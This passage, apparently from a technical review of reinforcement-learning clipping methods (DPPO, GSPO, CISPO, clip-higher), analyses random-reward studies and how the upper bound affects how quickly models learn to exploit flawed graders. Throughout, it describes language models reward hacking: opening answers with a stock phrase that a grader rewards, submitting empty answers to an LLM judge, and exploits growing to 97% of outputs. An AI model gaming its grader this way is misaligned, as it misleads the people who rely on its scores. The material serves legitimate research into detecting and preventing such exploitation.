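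| Old probability | Clip-higher (1.28) | BAPO at its loosest (3.0) | RIPO (0.02) | DPPO, KL (0.05) | DPPO, total variation (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0013 | 0.003 | 0.0055 | 0.054 | 0.201 |
| 0.01 | 0.0128 | 0.03 | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.21 |
| 0.10 | 0.128 | 0.30 | 0.145 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | None | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | None | None | 0.93 | 0.90 | None |

DPPO gives almost no protection while a token is rare. The first token of an exploit could go from one response in a hundred to one in five within a single batch before the total variation test removed its gradient. With a small learning rate, a token may never get near such limits, in which case the learning rate restrains the exploit rather than the clip.

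#### Results with DPPO

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with clip-higher in five large mathematics experiments, using models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. DPPO learned faster and had better final scores in all five. Clip-higher pushed entropy too high in every experiment, and its training collapsed in the one with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that already had reasoning training.

DPPO was also less sensitive to its settings than GRPO. It performed about equally well with total variation thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20, whereas GRPO's results varied noticeably with the upper bound. Since DPPO changes the limits on updates for both rewarded and penalized tokens, its advantage can't be attributed to the extra room for rewarded tokens alone.

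### Clipping whole responses

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) measures the change in a whole response. It divides the response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the old one, then takes the root that corresponds to the number of tokens:

$$w = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{response})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{response})}\right)^{1/\text{length}}$$

The ratio *w* is the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response. If *w* passes a bound in the direction the advantage favours, every token in the response loses its gradient. An average over many tokens changes very little, so the bounds are set very close to 1. Petrenko and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004.

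The protection depends on length, because the bound limits the average change per token:

| Response length | Largest rise in the response's total probability |
|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 1.2% |
| 617 tokens | 28% |
| 1,000 tokens | 49% |
| 4,096 tokens | 415% |

GSPO therefore restrains a very short exploit far more than a token-level clip does. A 30-token response that consists of little more than "Thought process:" loses its gradient almost as soon as it becomes more likely. In a 4,096-token response with the same opening, the first token's ratio could rise to about 5 before clipping removed the gradient if the other tokens' ratios stayed the same, and further if some of those tokens became less likely. GSPO would do little to restrain an exploit that adds a stock phrase to an otherwise normal long answer.

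On AppWorld's normal tasks, GSPO scored slightly higher than ADAPO with Qwen3-8B (56% compared with 53%) but lower with Qwen3-32B (69% compared with 78%). Entropy under GSPO ended close to its starting level with both models.

### Keeping the gradient outside the bounds

CISPO is the kind of clipping that *MiniMax-M1* adopted in place of clip-higher. It caps a token's weight in the update but keeps its gradient:

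$$\min(r, C)\;A\;\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The program treats the capped ratio as a constant, so the gradient flows only through the log-probability. If the cap *C* is 3, a token with a ratio of 10 has a weight of 3. Its weight would be 10 under the unclipped objective and zero under the ordinary clip. The cap limits how strongly one response can affect an update, but a token still contributes to the gradient however large its ratio is.

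Gradient-preserving clipping (GPPO), which Su and colleagues proposed in 2025, stays closer to PPO. Tokens that keep their gradient under the ordinary clip have the same weight in GPPO. The ordinary clip gives zero weight to rewarded tokens above the upper bound and penalized tokens below the lower bound. GPPO instead sets their weight to the bound they crossed, such as 1.2 for the upper bound or 0.8 for the lower.

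GPPO therefore limits rewards more tightly than CISPO does with a cap of 3, but it doesn't limit the penalty on tokens from failed responses that have become more likely. If such a token has become 20 times as likely, GPPO gives it a weight of 20, while CISPO gives it 3. Dual clipping was designed to limit the penalty in this case.

The simplified model used earlier shows how these rules affect a rare token. The token has an initial probability of 0.01 and an advantage of +3.87, and the optimiser reuses the same response at every update. The table gives the token's ratio.

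| Updates | Ordinary clip (1.2) | GPPO (1.2) | CISPO (3) | DPPO, KL (0.05) | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 2.39 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| 12 | 1.22 | 3.70 | 9.28 | 11.1 | 24.6 |

GPPO and CISPO prevent the runaway growth in the last column, but the token's probability still rises at every update. DPPO allows more growth than either at first, then removes the gradient once the probability passes about 0.078. In a one-pass recipe, these differences would matter mainly for a stock phrase that many responses share.

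### Where training collapses come from

Qi and colleagues compared these approaches on the same deliberately easy test that *Best Practice Critic Optimization* used. They made four updates per batch and trained in bfloat16 to expose numerical problems. Training with no bound collapsed, and CISPO with the weight capped at 3 collapsed even sooner. They suggest this happened because the cap mostly weakens the gradients of rare tokens, which biases the update. DPPO stayed stable and came close to a perfect score.

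CISPO was also unreliable in the larger experiments. Training collapsed suddenly and completely with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, and scores gradually declined with Qwen3-8B-Base. But removing the bounds doesn't always lead to failure. MiniMax trained M1 with CISPO, and in the comparison of four changes to the bounds, the run without clipping matched the standard bounds on average accuracy. Clipping-Free Policy Optimization omits clipping by design.

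To find the cause of the collapses, Qi and colleagues took the version with no bound and added back as little protection as possible. Blocking penalties on tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough to prevent collapse, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. The blocked updates never exceeded about 0.5% of the total. They suggest that lowering the probability of a token the model considers likely may damage what it learned before reinforcement learning.

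This run was stable without a limit on rewarded tokens. A developer who judges a clip only by training stability could therefore remove the upper bound and see no warning sign, even if the bound had been slowing the growth of an exploit.

DPPO's stability also depended on which probabilities represented the old policy. Training was stable when DPPO measured divergence from the probabilities that the sampling software had recorded. When Qi and colleagues recomputed those probabilities with the training software, the test meant to limit the mismatch between the two programs no longer measured it, so the mismatch grew and training collapsed.

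#### Stable training with a learned reward

Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO with a reward model, which is easier to exploit than a check against a known answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on general requests, using either GRPO or the total variation version of DPPO. The reward model's score rose faster under DPPO, reaching 51.3 after 150 steps and 70.3 after 450, compared with 36.7 and 45.2 under GRPO.

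At step 150, the improvement carried over to AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark in which a language model compares responses. Win rates corrected for length were 80.9% for the DPPO model and 77.1% for the GRPO model, compared with 59.4% before training. Later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, which Qi and colleagues interpret as reward hacking.

The paper doesn't give the later AlpacaEval scores for each method, so we can't tell whether DPPO reached that point sooner than GRPO. This is plausible because DPPO's reward grew faster, but at step 150 DPPO was still ahead on both measures.

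## Can clipping strengthen habits that the reward does not pay for?

A looser upper bound gives rare exploits more room to grow. A tight bound may, as a side effect, make a model's common habits more common even when the grader doesn't reward them. Most of the evidence for this comes from training runs that assigned rewards by coin flip.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and a series of increasingly poor rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems. The table shows its gains after 300 steps with each reward.

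| Reward | Which responses earned it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those matching a common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, by coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Those containing an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random reward had a similar effect when its probability was 0.3, 0.7 or 0.001, though the speed of improvement varied. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 responses include a rewarded response, and the other groups contribute nothing to training.

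Unlike Qwen models, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly did not improve or got worse when trained with random or incorrect rewards, though correct rewards could still improve them. Shao and colleagues concluded that the poor rewards were bringing out something Qwen had already learned.

### The growth of code-style reasoning

Their main candidate was a habit they call code reasoning, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B works through a problem by writing Python that it cannot run. The model did this in 65% of its responses before training and in about 90% or more after training with any of the poor rewards. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without it.

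Using code more often doesn't explain the whole improvement. If these accuracies had stayed the same while code reasoning rose to 90%, overall accuracy would have increased by only about 8 points, to 57.6%. Even if every response had used code, the gain would have been 11.5 points, about half of what the random reward produced. Responses must therefore also have improved in other ways. A published summary of *Spurious Rewards* attributes most of the gain to problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code, but that share includes any other improvement on those problems.

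Code reasoning seems to cause part of the gain. Shao and colleagues encouraged it in Qwen with a prompt that asked for Python and with a reward for using it, and both raised accuracy. In Llama and OLMo models, code reasoning was either absent or harmful, so encouraging it lowered accuracy. Code reasoning did not have to be rewarded for its usefulness to spread in Qwen.

### How clipping could favour common habits

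Random rewards do not favor code simply because most responses use it, according to slides that accompany *Spurious Rewards*. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so code receives most of the penalties as well as most of the rewards. With coin-flip rewards, the expected advantage of every response is zero, so without clipping the updates to each token's probability cancel on average.

Clipping breaks this balance because it removes only the rewards above the upper bound and only the penalties below the lower one. For coin-flip rewards in groups of 16, the average size of an advantage is about 0.97, so positive and negative advantages each contribute about 0.48. Multiplying by the ratio gives the average push that remains:

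| Token's ratio | Gradients that remain | Average push on the token |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | Penalties only | Down, at least 0.58 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Both | None |
| Below 0.8 | Rewards only | Up, at most 0.39 |

The clip therefore pushes tokens back towards the range between the bounds, but the downward push is stronger. A token whose probability drifts randomly will also usually reach a ratio of 1.2 sooner than 0.8, because 1.2 is proportionally closer to 1 (1.25 would be as far from 1 as 0.8 is). Rare tokens should lose some probability as a result, which fits the finding by Park and colleagues that upper clipping has the stronger effect on entropy under random rewards.

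Clipping can only push a sufficiently common token's probability up, because the token can never reach the upper bound. The slides give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. If the first token of a code solution is that common, clipping could make code reasoning more frequent even though the reward is random.

To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in some runs. In others, they kept the current and old policies equal, which leaves nothing to clip. Without clipping, results varied more between runs and improved little or not at all on average. This supports the explanation, although keeping the policies equal also changes how training divides responses among updates.

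Shao and colleagues became more confident in this account over time. The first version of their paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. The February 2026 revision and the abstract of the version published at ICML 2026 both present clipping bias as the explanation.

### Models can improve without clipping

Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment with the same model and training data and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and fell in some runs with clipping. The only setting they changed was the prompt, which told the model to put its final answer in a box.

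They also trained the model six times at each of two tighter clip settings, ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.10. Some runs failed to improve. Those that did improve ended at about 70% however tight the clip was, close to the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached with random rewards. Clipping is therefore not necessary for the improvement. It could still make improvement more likely, but six runs are too few to detect a moderate difference. For example, if clipping raised the success rate from half to three-quarters, the expected number of successes in six runs would rise only from 3 to 4.5.

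The same pattern appeared in a different model family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved both with and without clipping, but without clipping its training later collapsed. Clipping seems to have mattered for that model's stability rather than for its initial gain.

#### Entropy moved, but accuracy did not follow

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Chen and colleagues show that random updates alone can cause the rise if the policy is already skewed toward certain outputs.

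Suppose a random update is equally likely to double or halve the odds of the more likely of two options. If that option starts at 90%, it moves to 94.7% or 81.8%, and the average entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.340. If it starts at 60%, it moves to 75% or 42.9%, and the average entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.623. For small updates, the average entropy rises only if the option starts above about 82%. Chen and colleagues estimated the corresponding quantity for whole responses to 500 training questions and found that entropy should rise for 358 of them.

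Accuracy did not follow either trend reliably. When they trained the same Qwen model on harder AIME problems with random rewards and clipping, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated without much improvement. Without clipping, entropy rose, and accuracy improved in some runs and fell in others. They concluded that clipping controls entropy under random rewards but provides no useful learning signal.

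### The reward-misalignment account

Chen and colleagues propose another explanation, based on how many of a model's responses are already correct. When a coin flip determines the reward, some wrong responses receive it and some right ones don't. A strong model produces few wrong responses, so fewer of them receive a reward by accident.

They measure the damage by adding up the rewards of the correct responses after subtracting the group's mean. If *n* of the *G* responses are correct, this sum under accurate grading is

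$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

The damage is the amount by which the sum falls when coin flips replace the grader. Its average and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\text{damage}) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

| Correct responses out of 16 | Sum with accurate grading | Average damage | Standard deviation of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
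| 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The damage shrinks and becomes less variable as the number of correct responses rises above half. This could explain why accuracy curves are smoother for strong models. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for these models, a larger share of the damage comes from missed rewards and a smaller share from rewards for wrong responses.

But the average damage always equals the entire sum that accurate grading would give to correct responses, because grading by coin flip gives them no push on average. A strong model loses less only because accurate grading would have given its correct responses a smaller sum. The formula also gives the same damage for four correct responses as for twelve. It explains why strong models fluctuate less, but not why their average accuracy should rise.

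The experiments support a link with model strength. With clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved more than the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved on the hard AIME problems. These results could also mean that stronger models have more useful habits to bring out, as Shao and colleagues suggested for larger models.

### Is the clipping effect too small to matter?

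In their theoretical case against clipping bias, Chen and colleagues compare each response's unclipped objective, which they call the raw term, with the change that upper clipping makes to it. They prove that, under their assumptions, the average absolute size of the raw term is at least about 17 times that of the clipping correction.

Their figure follows from their inputs, and a simpler calculation with the same inputs gives an even larger ratio of the raw term to the correction. They assume that upper clipping affects 0.1% of tokens and that no token's probability ratio can exceed 1.649, which is 0.449 above the bound. The largest possible advantage in their calculation is 3.75. The correction therefore averages at most 0.001 × 0.449 × 3.75, or about 0.0017 per token, compared with at least 0.94 for the raw term, which is at least 550 times as large.

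The assumptions behind both figures are unrealistic, though. The proof requires every token in the vocabulary to have a probability of at least one in a million at every position. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, these minimums add up to 15%, so no token could have more than 85%. Park and colleagues found that real models often give their top token more than that.

The proof also uses the optimiser's learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, as the step size in a simplified model of training. With steps that small, only tokens with probabilities of a few in a million could reach a ratio of 1.2, but real training often clips ordinary words such as "therefore". The low clip fraction measured in the experiments is better evidence than the proof that clipping removes little of the total gradient.

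Another problem is that the bound compares values of the objective, while training follows the objective's gradient. At a ratio of 1.25, clipping lowers a rewarded token's term by only 0.05 times its advantage but removes the token's entire gradient.

#### Noise and bias accumulate differently

Even a correct comparison of sizes would not settle the question, because noise and bias accumulate at different rates. Coin-flip rewards push in varying directions, so their total effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of responses, while a bias in a constant direction grows in proportion to that number. If the noise in one response is *k* times as large as the bias, the accumulated bias equals the accumulated noise after about *k*² responses.

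That takes about 300 responses for a ratio of 17 and about 309,000 for a ratio of 556, the unrounded result of the simpler calculation. With 128 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt, 309,000 responses fill about 150 batches, or half of a 300-step run.

Both ratios use upper limits on the correction, so they do not estimate when clipping bias dominates. The real bias could be much smaller, and corrections from different responses could partly cancel. But a ratio of 17, or even 550, does not rule out a meaningful effect over hundreds of steps.

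The entropy results from Chen and colleagues show that the effect can accumulate. Clipping changed a steady rise in entropy into a steady fall, even though it affected only about one token in a thousand. The effect on accuracy depends on whether the responses that clipping favours are correct. To measure it, researchers need to average accuracy over many runs with and without clipping, so that the noise cancels.

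### Memorised problems and sensitive baselines

Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grading errors, cites evidence for this from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from partial statements, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

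Results from Shao and colleagues suggest the same thing. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. AIME 2025 was too recent for any model in the study to have learned it in earlier training. On that test, the poorer rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Contamination and clipping bias can both be correct explanations. A memorised solution already has high probability under the model, so clipping could make the model produce it more often. The favoured responses would then be correct because of contamination and become more frequent because of clipping.

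Chen and colleagues reply that their training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen's training data, but this doesn't remove the concern about the test problems. Their stronger reply is that random rewards also helped QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. However, they describe the Llama model's base and teacher models as contaminated on MATH-500 in one passage, but present the Llama family as uncontaminated in another.

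The gains are also hard to interpret because accuracy depends on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from bringing out abilities that a different prompt would also have brought out.

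Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several reinforcement learning studies, including this one. They argue that training should at least beat a better prompt alone. The reported gain has also changed over time. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by co-author Nathan Lambert, gives gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones.

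The gain from correct rewards exceeds the gain from random rewards by 7.7 points. Gao (2026) argues in *What Does "True Minus Random" Estimate?* that this difference is a biased estimate of the reward's contribution, because it mixes the value of a well-designed reward with the effect of making the model more consistent with its own most common answers.

### Do other algorithms respond to random rewards?

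In *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to compare four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They report that accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which follow the expected reward more directly, but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO. One GRPO run improved and another, which differed only in its random seed, got worse.

One study challenges the idea that random rewards reliably teach a model to reason, but part of its evidence supports the idea that clipping can strengthen a model's existing preferences. In a simple choice between two options with the same expected reward, GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a basic algorithm without clipping, did not. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this can't produce the drift if both options have identical reward distributions,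 because each option's expected advantage is still zero.

Oertell and colleagues' language-model results aren't directly comparable with those of the other two studies. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell's team limited responses to 1,024 tokens instead of 4,096, trained on different problems, used a learning rate one-fifth as large and halved the batch size. With the lower learning rate, the probability ratios would also have moved less, so fewer of them would have been clipped.

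#### Identical responses, different models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that what the model has already learned is important, and that explanations based on contamination and existing accounts of training both overlook it. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, and random rewards still produced large gains in some runs.

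In their most controlled experiment, they compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage that uses more selective and task-focused data. They saved responses from each checkpoint, assigned them random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same data. The table summarises 16 runs for each combination.

| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
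|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint improved more on average with either set of responses. Reward misalignment can't explain this difference, since both checkpoints trained on the same mistakes. Clipping bias could, because it would favour whatever was already likely under each checkpoint, and that differs between them. The experiment varied the model and the responses but not the clip, so it doesn't test this explanation.

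The averages also depend on a few lucky runs. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, more than 90% of the total gain across all 16 runs. In a separate test of 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the question with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no evaluation exceeded 23%. Random rewards seem to strengthen relevant behaviour only when the prompt already brings it out.

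### What this means for features that are already common

In both main accounts, clipping under random rewards concentrates probability on responses the model already favours, though Chen and colleagues deny that this explains the gain in accuracy. This concentration can spread a superficial feature, such as a format with a fixed set of headings, whether or not accuracy improves.

Purely random rewards are rare in practice, but an accurate reward can act like one for a feature unrelated to correctness. Suppose ten of sixteen responses use headings, and responses with and without them are equally likely to be correct. The expected advantage is then zero for both groups, as it is with a random reward. Clipping could still make headings more common, even though they don't affect the reward.

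The strength of this effect should depend on how common the feature is and on the upper bound. With a bound of 1.2, if the token that begins a heading has a probability of 0.6, upper clipping can still remove its gradient at 0.72. If the token starts above 0.833, its ratio can't reach the bound, while the ratios of its rarer alternatives still can. Raising the bound to 1.28 lets those alternatives grow further before they lose their gradient. Clip-higher should therefore slow the spread of a common feature that doesn't affect the reward, even though it also lets a rare exploit grow further before it is clipped.

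This is an inference from the mechanism. The random-reward studies tracked code reasoning rather than headings or length, and they didn't compare how fast it spread at upper bounds of 1.2 and 1.28. If the grader does reward headings, the effect of that reward is likely to outweigh the clipping bias, because it gives every token in a mixed group a positive or negative advantage, while clipping usually affects very few tokens.

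A tight clip also does not necessarily worsen overall results. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on school mathematics with partly random grading errors. When the grader accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones, accuracy was 57.0% with standard clipping, 57.4% with *DAPO*'s bounds, 51.3% without clipping and 50.3% with a much tighter clip. Each result came from a single run of 50 steps, so the small difference between the standard and *DAPO* bounds means little.

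A developer who sees a feature spread during training can't conclude that the grader rewards it. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* on the ICML website recommends training with spurious rewards as a diagnostic control. If headings, for example, spread about as fast with coin-flip rewards as with the real grader, the grader is probably not the main cause. Repeating the coin-flip run with one update per batch on fresh samples would then show whether clipping is responsible, because clipping would have no effect in that run.

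## Does a looser upper bound speed up exploitation of a flawed reward?

When a grader mistakenly rewards a superficial feature, the upper bound limits how much each batch can raise that feature's probability. If the grader always rewards the feature, raising the bound from 1.2 to 1.28 could let the feature become dominant in about a quarter fewer batches. That figure is calculated for an idealised case. In real training the change may make no difference, because something other than the bound may be limiting the feature's growth.

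*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of reward exploitation in programming tasks, defines exploitation onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the grader.

### How much sooner could an exploit take over?

In the stock-phrase example, where the model opens 1% of its answers with "Thought process:" and always gets full marks for it, onset comes when the probability of the phrase's first token reaches 0.5. If every batch raises that probability exactly to the upper bound, the number of batches needed is

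$$n = \frac{\ln(0.5/p_0)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})}$$

rounded up, where *p*₀ is the starting probability.

| Starting probability | Batches to onset at 1.2 | Batches to onset at 1.28 | Batches saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 35 | 26 | 9 |
| 0.0001 | 47 | 35 | 12 |

Before rounding, the looser bound cuts the time by 26% whatever the starting probability, so it saves the most batches for the rarest exploits. The actual time can be shorter than these figures, since a large step can carry a ratio past the bound, or longer, since a batch may push the token less far than the bound allows.

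Clip-higher could also help the model find an exploit, because higher entropy keeps rare openings in the samples. This matters mainly when batches are small. An opening with a probability of 0.001 would appear about eight times in a batch the size of *DAPO*'s, so it would be sampled even without clip-higher. In a batch of 256 responses, the default in the *SimHack* experiments, it has a 23% chance of appearing at least once. If higher entropy doubled the opening's probability, that chance would rise to 40%.

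### Exploits that work only some of the time

A grader might fall for the phrase in one batch and not in the next, for instance because it makes the mistake only on certain kinds of problem. If one batch raises the token to the upper bound and another lowers it to the lower bound, the combined effect is the product of the two bounds:

$$1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96 \qquad\qquad 1.28 \times 0.8 = 1.024$$

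Over each such pair of batches, the token loses 4% of its probability with the standard bounds and gains 2.4% with clip-higher. After 100 pairs, a token that started at a probability of 0.01 would be at about 0.0002 with the standard bounds and 0.11 with clip-higher.

By the same arithmetic, the phrase has to win in 55% of batches for its probability to grow when the bounds are 0.8 and 1.2, and in 47% when they are 0.8 and 1.28. At the loosest bounds BAPO allows, 0.9 and 3.0, about 9% would be enough.

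This calculation, too, only gives limits, because it assumes that every batch pushes hard enough to reach a bound. The pushes are often unequal. A lone success has a much larger advantage in magnitude than any of the failures around it, so the drops in the token's probability may stop well short of the lower bound. Luck also averages out in large batches. If 82 responses contain the phrase and the grader rewards half of them, the token gets one net push, whose direction depends on how those responses score compared with the others. Wins and losses would alternate only if the phrase appeared in a handful of responses per batch, or if the grader's mistakes came in clusters.

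There is some evidence that models do not learn unreliable exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the grader wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular trigger word. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. When a trigger earned reward only half of the time, the model did not learn to use it, because its average advantage was too low. Across the triggers, the damage tracked this average advantage multiplied by how often the model used the trigger at the start. A looser upper bound changes how quickly the model can act on an existing advantage, but it does not directly change the advantage or the initial frequency of the trigger.

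### Why the bound might make little difference

The figures of 22 and 16 batches above apply only if the bound limits the rise in the phrase's probability in every batch. If the reward raises that probability by 5% per batch, neither bound takes effect, and onset comes after 81 batches with either setting. The next table starts the probability at 0.01 and varies how much each batch would raise it without clipping.

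| Rise per batch without a clip | Batches to onset at 1.2 | Batches to onset at 1.28 | Batches to onset, no clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 10% | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 20% | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 25% | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| 50% | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| 100% | 22 | 16 | 6 |

Clip-higher makes a difference only in the last three rows. The average clip fraction doesn't reveal which row a real run belongs in.

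Reported exploitation times suggest that the upper bound is rarely the main limit on how fast exploitation develops over a whole run. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which researchers planted biases in a language model used as a grader. The policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases and never exploited the other two. If each step was one batch and the upper bound was 1.2, the bound alone could explain a 68-step delay only for a feature with a starting probability of about two in a million. For a more common feature, most of the delay must have had another cause.

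The bound could still have a small effect in the last stretch, when an exploit spreads fastest. Even if it binds in every batch while the exploit's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the rise takes 13 batches with a bound of 1.2 and 10 with a bound of 1.28. That three-batch difference would be hard to notice in a run of several hundred steps.

Chance also has a large effect. In another experiment in the same survey, 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed into exploiting a language-model grader, mostly by submitting empty answers. In a third experiment, six models were first trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained exploits. Two began to exploit the grader within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the other four did so little or not at all.

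#### Exploits that are already common

The upper bound hardly restrains a feature that many responses already contain. If the feature starts at a probability of 0.3, exploitation can begin within three batches with or without clip-higher, so the looser bound does not speed it up.

Reinforcement learning can lead a model to exploit a flawed grader in nearly all of its answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only part of the answer, and each prompt included a hint that would pass the check but was otherwise wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers that the grader would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were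 correct. Exploits had grown from roughly 30% of answers to 97%.

Their theory explains why an exploit speeds up as it spreads. Let *z* be the logarithm of the probability of an exploit divided by the probability of a correct answer. When an optimiser follows the grader's reward in very small steps, *z* changes at the rate

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

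Here *p* is the share of answers the grader accepts, and *q* is the share of those that are exploits. Each *s* is the direction the model's weights must move to make one group of answers more likely. The groups are exploits (*H*), correct answers (*G*) and rejected answers (*N*).

The first term measures spillover. It is positive if learning to produce correct responses rather than rejected ones also moves the model towards exploits, and negative if it moves the model away from them. The second term can't be negative and grows with *q*, so a common exploit receives more of the training signal than a rare one.

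Moya and colleagues also simulated a small policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers. When exploits made up 10% of accepted answers at the start, accuracy rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The formula has no clip, but it suggests that a tight upper bound could keep a rare exploit in the low range for longer while training still improves accuracy. The bound has little effect once the exploit has left that range.

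#### Correct solutions gain the same freedom

Clip-higher also lets the probability of rare correct solutions rise more in each update, and these solutions reduce the exploit's advantage. In a group of 16, an exploit's advantage falls from +3.87 when no other response succeeds to +0.48 when twelve others solve the problem properly. If a looser bound helps the model learn real solutions first, training reinforces the exploit less strongly.

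A looser upper bound can most help a solution that depends on several uncertain choices. If five uncertain tokens all reach the bound, moving it from 1.2 to 1.28 raises the ceiling on the sequence's probability ratio by 38%. For an exploit that depends on one token, the ceiling rises by only 7%. The five-token sequence may not get near its ceiling, though, because the model has to sample all five choices together before it can learn from them.

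Some evidence suggests that competition between correct answers and the exploit matters. Deng and colleagues found that exploitation began earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than under many other problem orders. They suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct answers remain to compete with the exploit. Gupta and Joshi also report that models are most likely to return to a failed exploit when they get little reward without exploiting.

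No setting of the clip can favour correct answers over exploits. Moya and colleagues prove that a method which uses only the grader's scores and the training records can't guarantee fewer exploits without also losing correct answers. The proof compares two worlds with the same scores and records but with the correct answers and exploits swapped, so any change that helps in one world does harm in the other. A ratio clip also uses only the scores and records, so the same limit should apply to it.

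#### Less clipping may weaken existing habits

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens behaviors that are already common, though Chen and colleagues dispute this. If Shao and colleagues are right, a looser upper bound could speed up the growth of a rare exploit that the grader rewards and slow the growth of a common feature that doesn't affect the reward. Whether clip-higher is better or worse overall would then depend on which of these a developer is worried about.

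### What have training runs measured?

A direct test would train the same model on the same flawed reward with upper bounds of 1.2 and 1.28, change nothing else, and compare when exploitation begins. *BandPO* and *Part I* varied the bound, but they used problems with checkable answers and measured accuracy, clipping and entropy. Experiments on image generation, chat and programming have measured exploitation, but they did not change the upper bound alone, so their results can strengthen or weaken the case for an effect but can't settle it.

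#### Image models whose upper bound never acted

In one kind of image generator, the upper bound had stopped working altogether. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, studied flow-matching models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Each step makes a partly random movement, and GRPO computes a ratio for that movement as it would for a token. The logarithm of the ratio is

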